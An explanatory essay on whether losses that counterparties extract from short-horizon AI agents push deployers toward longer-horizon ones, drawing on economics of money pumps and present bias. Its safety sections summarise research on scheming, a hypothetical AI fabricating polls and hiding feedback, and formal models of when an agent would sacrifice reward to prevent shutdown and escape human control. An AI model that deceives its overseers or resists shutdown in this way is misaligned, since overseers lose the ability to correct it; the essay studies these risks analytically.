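# Whether losses from short-horizon AI agents push their deployers toward longer-horizon ones

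## Short-horizon agents, their deployers, and the argument in five steps

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that acts on someone's behalf, such as by booking travel, writing and running code, placing orders or negotiating a price. Agents can differ in how far into the future they value the results of their actions. An agent scored only on today's earnings may give full weight to today's results and none to tomorrow's. Some AI safety researchers would welcome such agents, because an agent that places no value on the future has less reason to gather power or resist shutdown.

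The same indifference to tomorrow has a commercial cost. Anyone who trades with such an agent can offer it a gain today in exchange for a larger loss tomorrow, and the agent will accept. If the firm that uses the agent keeps bearing those losses, it has a reason to want an agent that looks further ahead, and the companies that build agents have a reason to supply one. The strength of that pressure depends on a chain of premises from economics, law and machine learning.

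### The parties and the terms

Suppose a bakery uses an agent to buy flour. The bakery is the *deployer*, the person or firm that puts the agent to work. In this simple case it is also the *principal*, the one whose money and goods the agent trades with. The *developer* is the company that trains the agent's underlying model and decides how to reward it. The *counterparty* is whoever the agent makes a deal with, here the flour mill.

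An *episode* is one bounded period of work, such as a day of ordering flour, after which someone scores the agent's performance. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later, instead defines an episode as the stretch of time over which training actively pressures a model to optimise. That stretch may differ from the unit a developer finds natural, such as a game of chess or a chat with a customer. Carlsmith points out that if training runs from January 1 to July 1, an episode in his sense may be far shorter than six months but cannot be longer, because nothing that happens after July 1 can affect the updates to the model.

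An *episode-myopic agent* gives no weight to anything after the current episode. Carlsmith describes a case in which each day's agent can either take 1 point of reward for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. An episode-myopic agent takes the point, so ten days of such agents collect 10 points in total. If each agent gave instead, they would collect 90 points over the same ten days, and the agent on day eleven would receive another 10.

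An agent scored one day at a time may still pursue results beyond that day. Carlsmith cites experiments from 2020 by Krueger and colleagues on simple agents in this kind of dilemma. Basic policy-gradient training, which reinforces actions according to the reward that follows them, produced agents that took the point. Some agents trained by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, passed the gift along almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignored reward in later episodes. An agent's goals can also extend beyond the period it is scored on. A model trained to collect gold coins in ten-minute windows could develop the goal of maximising gold coins over all time, since that goal may earn the same reward inside the window as the goal of maximising coins within it.

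A *money pump* is a series of trades that the agent finds acceptable when each is offered, but that together leave it or its owner with strictly less. In the standard example, a shopper prefers an orange to an apple, a pear to an orange and an apple to a pear, and will pay a cent for each upgrade. If the shopper starts with an apple, three swaps return the same apple and leave the shopper three cents poorer. *Coherence* means having preferences that fit together well enough that nobody can lead the agent into what it would itself count as a sure loss. For example, a shopper who ranks tea above coffee, coffee above juice and therefore tea above juice has preferences that don't form a cycle.

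The bakery's agent can be coherent in this sense while the mill pumps money out of the bakery. Suppose that every evening from Monday to Friday, the mill offers $20 off today's bill for a $30 surcharge on tomorrow's. An episode-myopic agent with a one-day episode accepts each time, because the $20 counts toward its score and the $30 falls on a day it gives no weight to. It also can't undo the surcharge from the day before. By Saturday the bakery has saved $100 and paid $150 in surcharges, a net loss of $50. Each day's agent acted in line with its own preferences, and only an owner who adds the days together would see the loss.

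### Goal horizon and task length

An agent's *goal horizon* is how far into the future it values outcomes. This differs from its "time horizon", a common measure of AI progress based on the length of task an agent can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running set of measurements from the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines a time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability. For example, the 50% time horizon of a GPT-5 agent is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The figure measures task difficulty, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than the human would. It doesn't measure what the agent values after the task ends.

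An episode-myopic agent whose episode lasts a week has reason on Monday to protect Friday's result, but no reason to protect anything the following Monday. Similarly, a contractor may spend a week rewiring a house, taking care that Thursday's work fits Monday's, and never think about the house after the final inspection.

Carlsmith makes a similar distinction about training. Training on month-long episodes penalizes a model for neglecting consequences within the month, but puts no direct pressure on it to care about the month after. He suspects that longer episodes still make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because a model practiced in reasoning about distant consequences already has many of the mental habits those goals would require. He admits that part of this intuition is hazy.

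An agent's *effective horizon* is how far ahead its behaviour takes account of consequences, whether or not it values them for their own sake. Carlsmith imagines a user who wants to make a billion dollars, legally and ethically, by the end of next year, and who asks an AI to propose the next steps. The AI cares only about the immediate reward the user gives for each proposal. If the user can recognise a good step without being able to invent one, and the AI cannot seize control of the reward, the AI's best way to earn reward may be to propose steps that really lead to the billion. Its goal horizon might then be minutes while its effective horizon is a year or more.

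### Why some safety researchers want short goal horizons

Misalignment is a mismatch between an AI system's goals and what people want from it, and a misaligned agent can do more when it has more time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an AI that helps plan a new city and has a long-horizon goal of building it to its own design. The AI talks the planners into its layout, fabricates polls in favour of the plan and hides negative feedback. DeepMind says the long horizon makes misalignment harder to address and could lead to severe harms.

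An agent that values only the near future has no reason to pursue a campaign like that. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), Holtman defines an agent that plans only N steps ahead however long it runs, so it never invests in a new capability that pays off only after step N. Errors in its reward function about the far future also have no immediate safety consequences, which makes an acceptable reward function easier to write. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that a myopic agent is more likely to give up a type of power after it has finished using it.

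How reassuring this is depends on the length of the episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on AI systems that pursue reward or something close to it, notes that seizing power takes many actions. An agent that gets its reward after building a single training environment is unlikely to seize power in time, unless agents collude across episodes. An agent that treats its whole deployment as one episode has much more time. Carlsmith uses "scheming" to mean doing well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. He puts the chance of it at about 25% for a goal-directed, somewhat-better-than-human model trained by standard methods on diverse, long-horizon tasks, and lists training on shorter-horizon tasks among the fairly simple ways to reduce that risk.

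The effect on shutdown is easiest to see with numbers. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an agent that earns one unit of reward per step and faces a probability p, at every step, that its operators shut it down for good. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the value of reward for each step of delay. The agent can leave the risk alone, which is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)) to it. Or it can give up the current step's reward, pay a one-time cost C and remove the risk permanently, which is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C. Removing the risk pays whenever C is below

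$$C^* = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

With γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk per step, C* is 99 − 50.25, so the far-sighted agent would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to escape human control. With γ = 0.5, the threshold is negative even at a 50% risk per step, so the agent would not try to escape even if it had to give up nothing. Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds and that the agent has no aversion to trying, so the model isolates the effect of the horizon and does not estimate how likely a real system is to try.

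Saklakov's agents discount the future gradually, whereas an episode-myopic agent gives no weight to anything after the episode ends. If the same calculation is done with this cutoff, a 1% risk and no discounting before the cutoff, whether the agent would give up reward to remove the risk depends on how many steps remain. With fourteen or fewer left, it would give up nothing. With a hundred left, it would give up as much as about 36 steps' worth of reward, so the end of the episode offers little protection if it is far enough away.

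The philosopher Elliott Thornley proves a more general result in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). Under a few conditions on an agent's preferences, the more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice early on to influence whether someone later presses its shutdown button. His example is an agent whose goal is to discover facts. If it is patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first, and a step without discoveries is worth nothing to it, it will forgo 50 facts at the first step to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering 101 at the second. Thornley finds training impatient agents promising, but patience is part of what makes an agent useful, so a developer who reduces it gives up some usefulness. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad criticizes the wider safety case, arguing that the case for catastrophic resistance to shutdown needs substantial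 further assumptions and that some of the proposed remedies reduce performance considerably.

### The argument from the deployer's losses

Customers have long-term goals, which is a simple reason to expect long goal horizons anyway. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* predicts demand for non-myopic agents for this reason, and Carlsmith later gives the example of a firm that wants to be as profitable as possible in a year and wants AI that aims at exactly that. The argument from exploitation is narrower, and would apply even to a bakery that is satisfied with an agent that does good work one day at a time.

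1. **Counterparties can extract value from episode-myopic agents across episodes.** They offer something that raises the score of the present episode and recover more than its cost in a later one, as the mill does with its surcharge.
2. **The loss falls on the deployer.** The surcharge comes out of the bakery's account, and neither the developer nor the mill makes it good.
3. **Deployers notice the loss and trace it to the short horizon.** The bakery has to see that it is overpaying for flour, and has to put this down to the agent's indifference to tomorrow and not to poor bargaining or stale price data.
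4. **Competition penalises deployers who go on losing.** A bakery across the street whose agent turns the surcharge down can sell bread for less, so the first bakery must fix the problem or lose customers.
5. **A longer-horizon agent is the cheapest remedy.** The bakery could instead forbid its agent to sign anything that binds a later day, or have a manager approve every order, but these fixes cost more than switching to an agent that values next week's money.

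*Conclusion:* deployers will favour agents with longer goal horizons, and that demand pushes developers to build them, whatever the agent's own coherence.

The argument supports only a somewhat longer horizon. A goal horizon of a few months would be enough for an agent to reject the mill's offer. Carlsmith notes of commercial incentives in general that wanting an AI that cares about next year's profit is not the same as wanting one that cares about the galaxies in the year five trillion. The argument also concerns what developers have reason to build, and does not establish whether their training methods would produce the horizon they aim for.

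The better-known rival argument starts from the agent and relies on decision-theoretic theorems about sure losses. On this view, if others can exploit an agent, it has its own reason to become coherent, or training will make it coherent, and coherence brings long-term goals.

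## How a counterparty profits from an agent that ignores later episodes

The mill's offer to the bakery ran for only five days. A year-long deal with the same structure shows more clearly where the money goes.

Suppose a firm uses an agent to fill its purchase orders and scores it at the end of each month on the cash left in the account. In January a supplier offers to take 100 off the bill if the agent signs a clause that will cost the firm 150 in February. The agent gives no weight to later months, so it signs. In February the supplier collects the 150 and makes the same offer again, with the next 150 due in March.

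February's agent can't undo the old debt. The month's cash is down by 150 if it refuses the new clause, but by only 50 if it signs. Signing therefore raises its score by 100, as it did in January, and the same holds in every later month whatever the earlier agents did.

| Month | New clause | Old debt | Change in cash | Firm's running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | +100 | 0 | +100 | +100 |
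| February | +100 | −150 | −50 | +50 |
| March | +100 | −150 | −50 | 0 |
| April | +100 | −150 | −50 | −50 |
| May to December | +100 each month | −150 each month | −50 each month | −450 by the end of December |
| Next January, no new clause | 0 | −150 | −150 | −600 |

Each clause costs the firm a net 50, so twelve cost 600. The running total doesn't fall below zero until April, so a firm watching only its bank balance would see nothing wrong for the first three months. The supplier gains what the firm loses. It puts up 100 once, recovers it by March, and funds every later discount from the firm's earlier payments.

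The clause is in effect a loan at 50% interest a month. The example assumes that the firm can't earn more than 50% on the money within the month, since otherwise the loan would benefit it. The agent would also accept much worse terms. Its score puts no limit on the later cost, so it would sign just as readily if the clause cost 1,500. Only the firm's ability to pay and the chance that somebody notices limit what the supplier can charge.

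### Whether any month's agent made a mistake

*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on short-horizon agents as a possible route to safe AI, illustrates the same structure with a button that gives an agent +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. In a long line of agents that all press it, each one after the first gets −9, and would have got 0 if nobody had pressed. Each agent still scores 1 more by pressing than by not pressing. Likewise, with the clause, every agent from February onwards finishes its month 50 down, and would have broken even if nobody had signed.

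The essay raises the possibility that even an agent that cares only about its own episode could have a reason to leave the button alone. It might reason that its predecessors think as it does, so if it refuses, they have probably refused too. This reasoning is harder to sustain in the firm's case, because February's agent can see from the accounts that January's agent signed, and refusing now won't remove the debt. One commenter on the essay also expects policy-gradient training to push reward-seeking agents away from this kind of cooperation, which fits the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

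Philosophers have studied many sequences of choices that seem right individually but wrong as a whole. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, discusses a Russian nobleman, first imagined by Derek Parfit, who is a fervent leftist at 20 and knows that he will be a fervent rightist by middle age. He gives $50,000 to the left when young and $50,000 to the right at 60, and the two gifts cancel out. At both ages he would rather have kept all the money than made both gifts. Hedden compares cases like this to a prisoner's dilemma between a person's earlier and later selves. He argues that they don't show the underlying preferences to be irrational, because a person can only choose among the decisions available at the time. By contrast, Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, calls one form of caring less about the future irrational because others can exploit it.

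The firm's loss doesn't depend on who is right about this. At 20, the nobleman already dislikes where the whole sequence leads, whereas January's purchasing agent finishes 100 ahead and doesn't care about the rest of the year. Hedden points out that people who can bind their later selves will avoid these sequences. January's agent wouldn't bind its successors even if doing so were free. In this example, only the firm cares about all twelve months, so only the firm has a reason to bind them.

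### What the supplier needs

The scheme depends on four conditions, and the loss stops if any one of them fails.

- Something valuable has to last from one month to the next. Here it is the firm's bank account, along with its obligation to pay. If the firm instead gave each month's agent a fresh prepaid card and owed nothing beyond the balance, the supplier could not reach February's money and would have no reason to give up 100 in January. Training environments often have this kind of clean break. One reader of *Open Problems with Myopia* found it very strange that a button could change the reward in a later episode, and another replied that breaking the independence of episodes was the point of the example. A business can't reset its debts every month.
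- The agent needs the authority to commit the firm's later money. If every contract that reaches past the end of the month requires a manager's approval, the agent will still want to sign, but its signature will bind nobody and the supplier won't pay for it. Standards for this are at an early stage. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of failures in autonomous AI agents, reports that the US standards agency NIST announced an initiative in February 2026 with agent identity and authorization among its priorities.
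- Someone has to be able to collect later. If the supplier will be out of business by February, or can't enforce the clause, the 100 is a gift. The collector need not be the same firm each time. Twelve suppliers who each make the offer once will take the same 600 between them.
- No record or rule can stand in the way. If the firm charges the 150 to the score of the month in which the agent signs, January's agent faces 100 − 150 = −50 and declines. A flat ban on clauses that cost later months has the same effect.

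Competition can also shrink the loss while all four conditions hold, since rival suppliers may bid the 100 up towards 150.

It also matters that the agent takes the offers one at a time. In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, Rabinowicz (2014) argues that if a competent agent wants to be better off, traders can exploit it only when it decides on their offers separately. A manager who saw all twelve clauses together in January would count 1,200 coming in and 1,800 going out, and refuse. January's agent would still sign its own clause if it saw all twelve, because it is indifferent to the others. Rabinowicz also argues that knowing the schedule of offers in advance is not enough to protect someone who still decides on each offer as it arrives. The purchasing agent decides this way, so it could know in January that eleven more offers were coming and sign anyway.

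### Three kinds of short horizon

"Short-horizon" can describe agents that lose money in quite different ways. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, provide a way to tell them apart. Write $d_t^k$ for the weight that an agent gives, at time k, to a reward that arrives at time t. The agent is *time-consistent* if it never abandons a plan merely because time has passed. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this holds in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a constant $\alpha_k$ such that

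$$d_t^k = \alpha_k\, d_t^1 \quad \text{for all } t \ge k.$$

The weights on all future dates may grow or shrink together as the agent ages, but the ratio between any two must stay the same.

**Fixed episodes.** The purchasing agent works in fixed episodes. Its weights don't change during the month, so it passes the test. The plan it makes on the 1st is still the best plan on the 20th. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) uses the same set-up, under the name "fixed lifetime".

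Nobody can trade this agent back to its starting position at a loss within one episode. It sells anything that pays out after the episode too cheaply, but it does so only once, because its episode is over by the time the loss occurs. The loss recurs only because the firm starts another episode. Suppose the firm holds a credit note that will pay 120 in March. January's agent will sell the note for 1, and March's agent will buy it back for 119 just before it pays out. Each agent has gained 1 by its own count, while the firm has lost 118 and holds the note it started with.

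Longer episodes make these cheap sales rarer. If the firm scored its agent once a year, the agent would refuse the supplier's clause from January to November, because the cost would fall within the same year. It would sign only in December, so the firm would lose 50 over the year instead of 600.

Other agents, such as Holtman's N-step planner, have a rolling horizon, which means they always look the same distance ahead. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to this month and next month and none to anything later. It gives March a weight of 0 in January and a weight of 1 in February. The agent is not time-consistent, because multiplying 0 by a constant can't give 1.

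Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent that looks two steps ahead can collect a reward or wait for a slightly larger one. At the first step it decides to wait, intending to collect 2/3 at the second. At the second step it can see a larger reward, so it waits again, and it continues this way forever, earning nothing. Lattimore and Hutter add that programs with a fixed search depth are common in games and rarely get into serious trouble, presumably because few games have rewards arranged in this way. A counterparty, however, can choose to arrange its offers this way.

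A trader can use a true money pump on this agent, of the circular kind that Gustafsson (2022) describes. In the earlier example, the firm holds a credit note for 120 in March. In January the supplier offers to exchange it, for a fee of 5, for a note that pays 100 in February. The agent's horizon doesn't reach March, so it compares 100 with nothing and pays the fee. In February, before the new note pays out, the supplier offers to reverse the exchange for another 5. The agent's horizon now includes March, so it prefers 120 to 100 and pays again. The firm has its original note back and is 10 poorer. Unlike the agents with fixed episodes, this agent has lost by its own standards, because in both January and February it would have preferred keeping the note to making the two exchanges.

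The agent could have escaped by predicting in January what it would do in February. But *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009), a mathematical paper on investment decisions, points out a difficulty with doing this under any rolling horizon. To work out tomorrow's choice, a decision-maker has to consider everything up to tomorrow's horizon, which is one day later than today's. It may as well use that longer horizon today, and repeating the step extends the horizon into the distant future. An agent that predicted its own choices this way could have a much longer effective horizon even if it still valued only two months.

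**Present bias with a mistaken forecast.** The last kind of agent does care about the distant future, but gives extra weight to the present and wrongly expects to be more patient later. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, works through a case with three days of consumption, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$. The consumer ranks her options on the first and second days by

$$U_1 = \ln c_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln c_2 + \ln c_3), \qquad U_2 = \ln c_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln c_3.$$

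On day one she gives days two and three equal weight, and expects to keep doing so. But when day two arrives, she gives it twice the weight of day three.

Suppose a person's preferences change from one day to the next. She starts with 3 units for the first day, 2 for the second and 1 for the third. On day one, a trader offers her about 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 in exchange, and she accepts because she ranks the two bundles equally. On day two, the trader offers 1.84 and 0.92 for her remaining 1.46 and 1.46, and she accepts again because she now ranks these equally. She ends up with 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92, which is less than she started with on every day, and the trader keeps about a third of a unit in total. Ainslie (2006), in *Emotion*, describes the general method as buying a good from such a person when they undervalue it and selling it back at a profit when they overvalue it.

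In Laibson's example, a consumer who correctly predicted her day-two preferences would keep her original 3, 2 and 1. The result also depends on a single trader making take-it-or-leave-it offers, since Laibson and Yariv (2007) show in *Safety in Markets* that competition protects consumers whom a monopolist could exploit.

The supplier's clause would also work on a present-biased agent. If the agent gives all later months half weight, the 150 due in February counts as only 75 in January, less than the immediate gain of 100, so it signs. In January it values the gain from February's offer at 50 and the later payment at 75, so it expects to refuse, but when February comes it signs again. Correctly forecasting this would not stop it from signing, because each signature is worth 25 to it at the time, whatever it does later. The forecast would give it a reason to want a binding rule, since in January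 it would value a whole year of signing at −250. Its goal horizon already covers the year, but to refuse the clause it would have to give next month's money more than two-thirds of the weight it gives this month's.

### A test for whether the horizon caused the loss

Only some of agents' losses give deployers a reason to want a longer-horizon agent. These are the losses that a longer goal horizon would have prevented if the agent's beliefs, skills and authority, and the offers it received, had stayed the same. To prevent a loss, the horizon must reach the date on which the cost falls, and the agent must give that date enough weight to affect its choice.

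If a customer persuades a sales agent to accept 60 for goods that cost the firm 80, the firm loses 20 that day, and the agent's score for the day already includes the loss. The cause is poor bargaining, so a longer horizon would not have helped. An agent that cared about the next ten years could be persuaded in the same way.

An agent's horizon usually makes no difference to whether a forged instruction succeeds. For example, a fraudster writes to the agent in the name of the finance director and asks it to send 5,000 to a new account. If the agent believes the message is genuine, it will pay regardless of its horizon, and the firm needs a better way to check who is giving orders. The horizon does matter if the agent suspects a forgery but skips the check because checking takes time today and the loss will only appear next month. An agent that valued next month's money would have had a reason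 to check.

Losses at deadlines are harder to classify. Suppose an agent is selling surplus stock, and a buyer knows that the firm will score the agent on its cash at midnight on the 31st. The buyer waits until that evening and offers 70 for stock that would fetch 100 the next morning. The agent accepts because cash received after midnight won't count towards its score. No debt passes to the next month, but the short horizon still causes the loss, since an agent that valued the next day's cash would have waited. If the stock were fish that would spoil overnight, a far-sighted agent would also accept 70, so the horizon would not be the cause.

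The supplier's clause clearly passes the test. Given the same information and offers, an agent that gave full weight to money in February would have rejected the first clause and every one after it.

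## When competition among counterparties removes the loss

The supplier in the purchasing example could pay 100 for a clause worth 150 because no rival was bidding up the price. Economists have studied how competition protects against such losses, mostly for human consumers whose preferences change from day to day, and their results apply only partly to AI agents.

### One trader or many

Laibson's three-day consumer, who halves the weight of all later days and doesn't foresee doing so again, shows how much difference a rival makes. On day one, her starting bundle of (3, 2, 1) is worth

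$$\ln 3 + \tfrac12(\ln 2 + \ln 1) \approx 1.445.$$

A lone trader looks for the bundle that gives her the same value with the fewest units. Since she currently weights days two and three equally, that bundle has the form (2x, x, x), and matching her 1.445 requires x ≈ 1.4565:

$$\ln 2.913 + \tfrac12(\ln 1.4565 + \ln 1.4565) \approx 1.445.$$

She gives up 6 units for about 5.83. On day two she holds 1.4565 units for each remaining day, which she now values at 1.5 × ln 1.4565 ≈ 0.564. The cheapest bundle of equal value puts twice as much on day two as on day three:

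$$\ln 1.835 + \tfrac12 \ln 0.9175 \approx 0.564.$$

The trader has kept 0.17 units on the first day and 0.16 on the second.

If traders compete, and a unit on one day trades for a unit on any other, she can get full value for her 6 units. On day one she trades them for (3, 1.5, 1.5), which raises her utility from 1.445 to 1.504. On day two she changes her mind and trades the remaining (1.5, 1.5) for (2, 1), which raises her utility from 0.608 to 0.693 without any loss of units.

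| | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| After the trade on day one | (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) |
| After the trade on day two | (2.91, 1.84, 0.92) | (3, 2, 1) |
| Total units | 5.67 | 6 |

A consumer who foresees her own behaviour avoids the loss even without competition. She knows that whatever remains on day two will end up split two to one, so she judges any offer on day one as if it had the form (c₁, 2c, c). The lone trader then minimises c₁ + 3c while keeping her utility at 1.445. The solution is c₁ = 3 and c = 1, which is the bundle she already owns, so he can't profit from trading with her.

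### What the theorem covers

Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved the general result that, in a competitive economy, no consumer makes a sequence of trades that strictly reduces her endowment, whatever she believes about her own future behaviour. The theorem requires time-separable preferences, meaning that her utility is a sum with one term for each day, so Monday's dinner doesn't affect how much she wants Tuesday's. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) sets out the other conditions: consumers know current and future prices, those prices don't change, and more consumption on any day always adds utility, though at a diminishing rate.

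Competition removes the loss because a trader who offers a consumer worse than the market price loses her business to a rival. At market prices, every trade swaps one bundle for another of equal value. A bundle that gave her less than her endowment on one day and no more on any other would cost less than the endowment. She would have money left over, and a consumer who always wants more would spend it.

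Without separability, the consumer may prefer to waste money. Selden and Wei describe a counterexample from Laibson and Yariv in which she cares on day one only about consumption on day three. At equal prices, her day-two preferences lead her to leave less for day three the richer she is. On day one she therefore gains by throwing wealth away, and she can end up with a bundle worth less than her endowment even though every price was fair.

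Trading costs can also leave a loss, because somebody has to pay them even when competition pushes a trader's margin to zero. In the 2004 version of their paper, Laibson and Yariv found that once transactions cost something, money pumps are plausible only when people hold mistaken beliefs about their own future behaviour. If each trade costs the three-day consumer 0.05 units, she still makes both, because each looks worthwhile at the time. She finishes with about (2.98, 1.95, 0.98), a little less on every day. A consumer who foresaw the second trade would not pay for the first.

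The theorem also guarantees only that the total value of the consumer's holdings at market prices won't fall. She can keep the total and still regret the result. Laibson gives her a different start, (2.5, 2, 1.5), and lets her trade in competitive markets. She ends at (3, 2, 1), which still adds up to 6. By her preferences on day one, the value of the whole sequence drops from 1.466 to 1.445. On day two she also does worse than under the original plan, since she has the same 2 units that day and less to look forward to, and on day three she has 1 unit instead of 1.5.

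Even if she foresees that she will trade again on day two, her best choice is to take 3 units on day one. If she kept to her 2.5 units on day one, she would rearrange the other 3.5 on day two into about 2.33 and 1.17, and on day one she values that outcome at only 1.417. A binding plan would help, but Laibson notes that she would have to know she needed one, and that no third party could be allowed to unwind it.

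### Competition on the price that the buyer looks at

Sellers compete on whatever buyers consider when they choose. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) gives the example of a hotel room that costs $100 to supply. Guests who don't think about extras when they book will later spend $20 on parking, telephone calls and room service, which cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $80, so the hotel only breaks even, although the extras stay expensive.

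A rival that advertised free extras and a $100 room would struggle to win guests. A guest who has learned about the extras can book the $80 room and avoid them, for a total of $90 including $10 worth of inconvenience. The rival's advertising would therefore educate customers who then stay with the original hotel. Gabaix and Laibson conclude that high hidden prices can persist even with many competitors and free advertising.

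An episode-myopic agent would behave much like the unaware guest even if it understood the February surcharge, because the surcharge has no effect on its choice. Suppose one supplier pays 100 today and collects 105 in February, while another pays 101 today and collects 150. The agent picks the second. Suppliers therefore have a reason to raise today's payment but none to reduce the later charge. Explaining the surcharge would not change this, because the agent isn't missing any information.

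Competition may still return the money by raising the payment today. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, call this the "safety-in-markets" argument and describe an important obstacle to it. Sellers who pay large sums up front to win customers also attract people who take the money and avoid the later charges. The paper cites an estimate that German banks earned €2,560 a year per customer from securities transactions. Even if serving a customer cost €1,500 and each stayed only a year, a bank would have to give every new customer over €1,000 to return the profit, and many people would open an account just to collect it. Banks can therefore offer much less and keep the difference, despite competition.

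The same fear could limit what suppliers pay for a clause. A supplier known to pay 145 in cash for a signature might attract shell companies that sign, take the money and disappear before February. If suppliers therefore paid no more than 110, the firm would still lose 40 on every clause, however many suppliers there were.

A borrower who misjudges her own self-control can do badly even when lenders make no profit. *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) models a consumer who borrows now and repays over two later periods. When the first repayment falls due, she gives the last one a weight of β, which is less than 1. Suppose that β is 1/2, that repaying x in one period reduces her welfare by x²/2 through effort or hardship, and that interest is zero. A consumer who knows her own β borrows 2 and repays 1 in each period, so her welfare is 2 −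 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.

A consumer who slightly overestimates her β gets a very different contract. Lenders offer her a loan of 3 and let her repay either about 1.73 in the first period and nothing after that, or 1 and then 2. She expects to choose the first option, which is cheaper. When the time comes, the two options are equally burdensome at her true β, so a tiny inducement is enough to make her delay. She repays 3 in total and the lender makes no profit, but her welfare is 3 − 0.5 − 2 = 0.5, half of what the other consumer gets. The contract works this way even if she believes her β is 0.51, because at that value delay looks slightly worse than early repayment.

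This criticism applies most directly to a present-biased agent with a mistaken forecast. A purchasing agent that gives later months no weight has no forecast to get wrong. A penalty for taking money early is also weak evidence that anyone has exploited an agent. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) models borrowers whose patience varies at random but whose preferences are consistent over time. Competing lenders still give worse terms to borrowers who turn out to be impatient, even when they predict their own patience correctly. In that case, a regulator facing the same constraints as the lenders couldn't make borrowers better off.

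### An agent that trades with someone else's money

In the purchasing example, effective competition would greatly reduce the firm's loss. The annual loss is twelve times the gap between 150 and the price of the clause, so it is 600 at a price of 100, 60 at 145, and zero at 150. Suppliers who could earn 1% a month on their money would stop bidding at about 148.50. This would leave the firm with a cost of roughly 18 a year, which is ordinary interest on a loan.

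This is close to the result for consumers, but the theorem doesn't strictly apply, because it assumes that the trader always wants more on every date, and January's agent places no value on February. The agent might still get a fair price for anything it sells, because it tries to get as much cash today as it can. But it has no reason not to give away February's money. If a supplier asked for an extra 20 in February and offered nothing in return, the agent would be indifferent, and its response might depend on a default setting.

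The larger problem is that competition corrects the price of a commitment but not its size. At any price above zero, January's agent has reason to sell as large a claim on the firm's future money as its authority allows. Competition may even increase the amount, since a supplier that can collect 1,500 in February can outbid one that can collect only 150. The firm might get nearly 1,500 in January for that promise and lose almost nothing in total. It would then need to keep the cash until February to pay the bill, and to pay February's wages too if the agent had sold the income meant for them.

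Whether the firm keeps the cash depends on how it scores the agent. An agent scored on its closing bank balance has a reason to leave the money in the account. Suppose instead that the firm scores the agent on January's sales and lets it spend on advertising. The agent sells the next eleven months' expected receipts for a fair price of 110,000 and spends it all on a campaign that brings in 30,000 of profit before the campaign's cost. The firm is then 80,000 poorer, even though every supplier and advertiser charged the market rate.

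No counterparty money-pumped the firm in this case. A consumer who moves from (10, 10, 10) to (30, 0, 0) isn't money-pumped either, because she has 20 more units to enjoy on the first day. The theorem treats those units as a benefit to the person who chose the trade. But when an agent spends on behalf of a firm, the firm may get very little from what the agent buys.

Governments that borrow on behalf of their citizens are a close parallel. DeMarzo, He and Tourre (2023), in *Sovereign Debt Ratchets and Welfare Destruction*, study an impatient government that can't commit to a path for its debt and borrows from competing lenders. When it can trade continuously, it ends up no better off than it would be without access to credit, and citizens more patient than the government are strictly worse off. In the 2021 version, DeMarzo and colleagues explain that the gains from borrowing disappear as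 lenders compete with each other and the government competes with itself. Self-imposed limits on borrowing recover some of those gains. A deployer with an impatient agent is in a similar position to the citizens, but it can usually set the limits itself.

### Bargaining with no rival

Many business deals have only one counterparty. Suppose an agent negotiates with the only workshop that can repair a firm's old packing machine, and a repair would create 100 of value for the two sides to divide. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analyses two parties who take turns proposing a split until one accepts. Each party has a discount factor (d₁ for the agent, d₂ for the workshop), which is the fraction of a payoff's value that remains after one round of delay.

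Let x be the share the agent keeps when it proposes, and y the share the workshop keeps when it proposes. Each side offers the other just enough that waiting isn't worthwhile, so

$$1 - x = d_2 y, \qquad 1 - y = d_1 x.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives the share of the first proposer:

$$x = \frac{1-d_2}{1-d_1 d_2}.$$

If both discount factors are 0.9 and the agent proposes first, it gets 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. If the agent's factor falls to 0.5, it gets 0.1/0.55, or about 18%. It gets even less if the workshop proposes first.

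| Agent's discount factor (workshop's is 0.9) | Agent's share if it proposes first | Agent's share if the workshop proposes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 53% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 9% |
| 0 | 10% | 0% |

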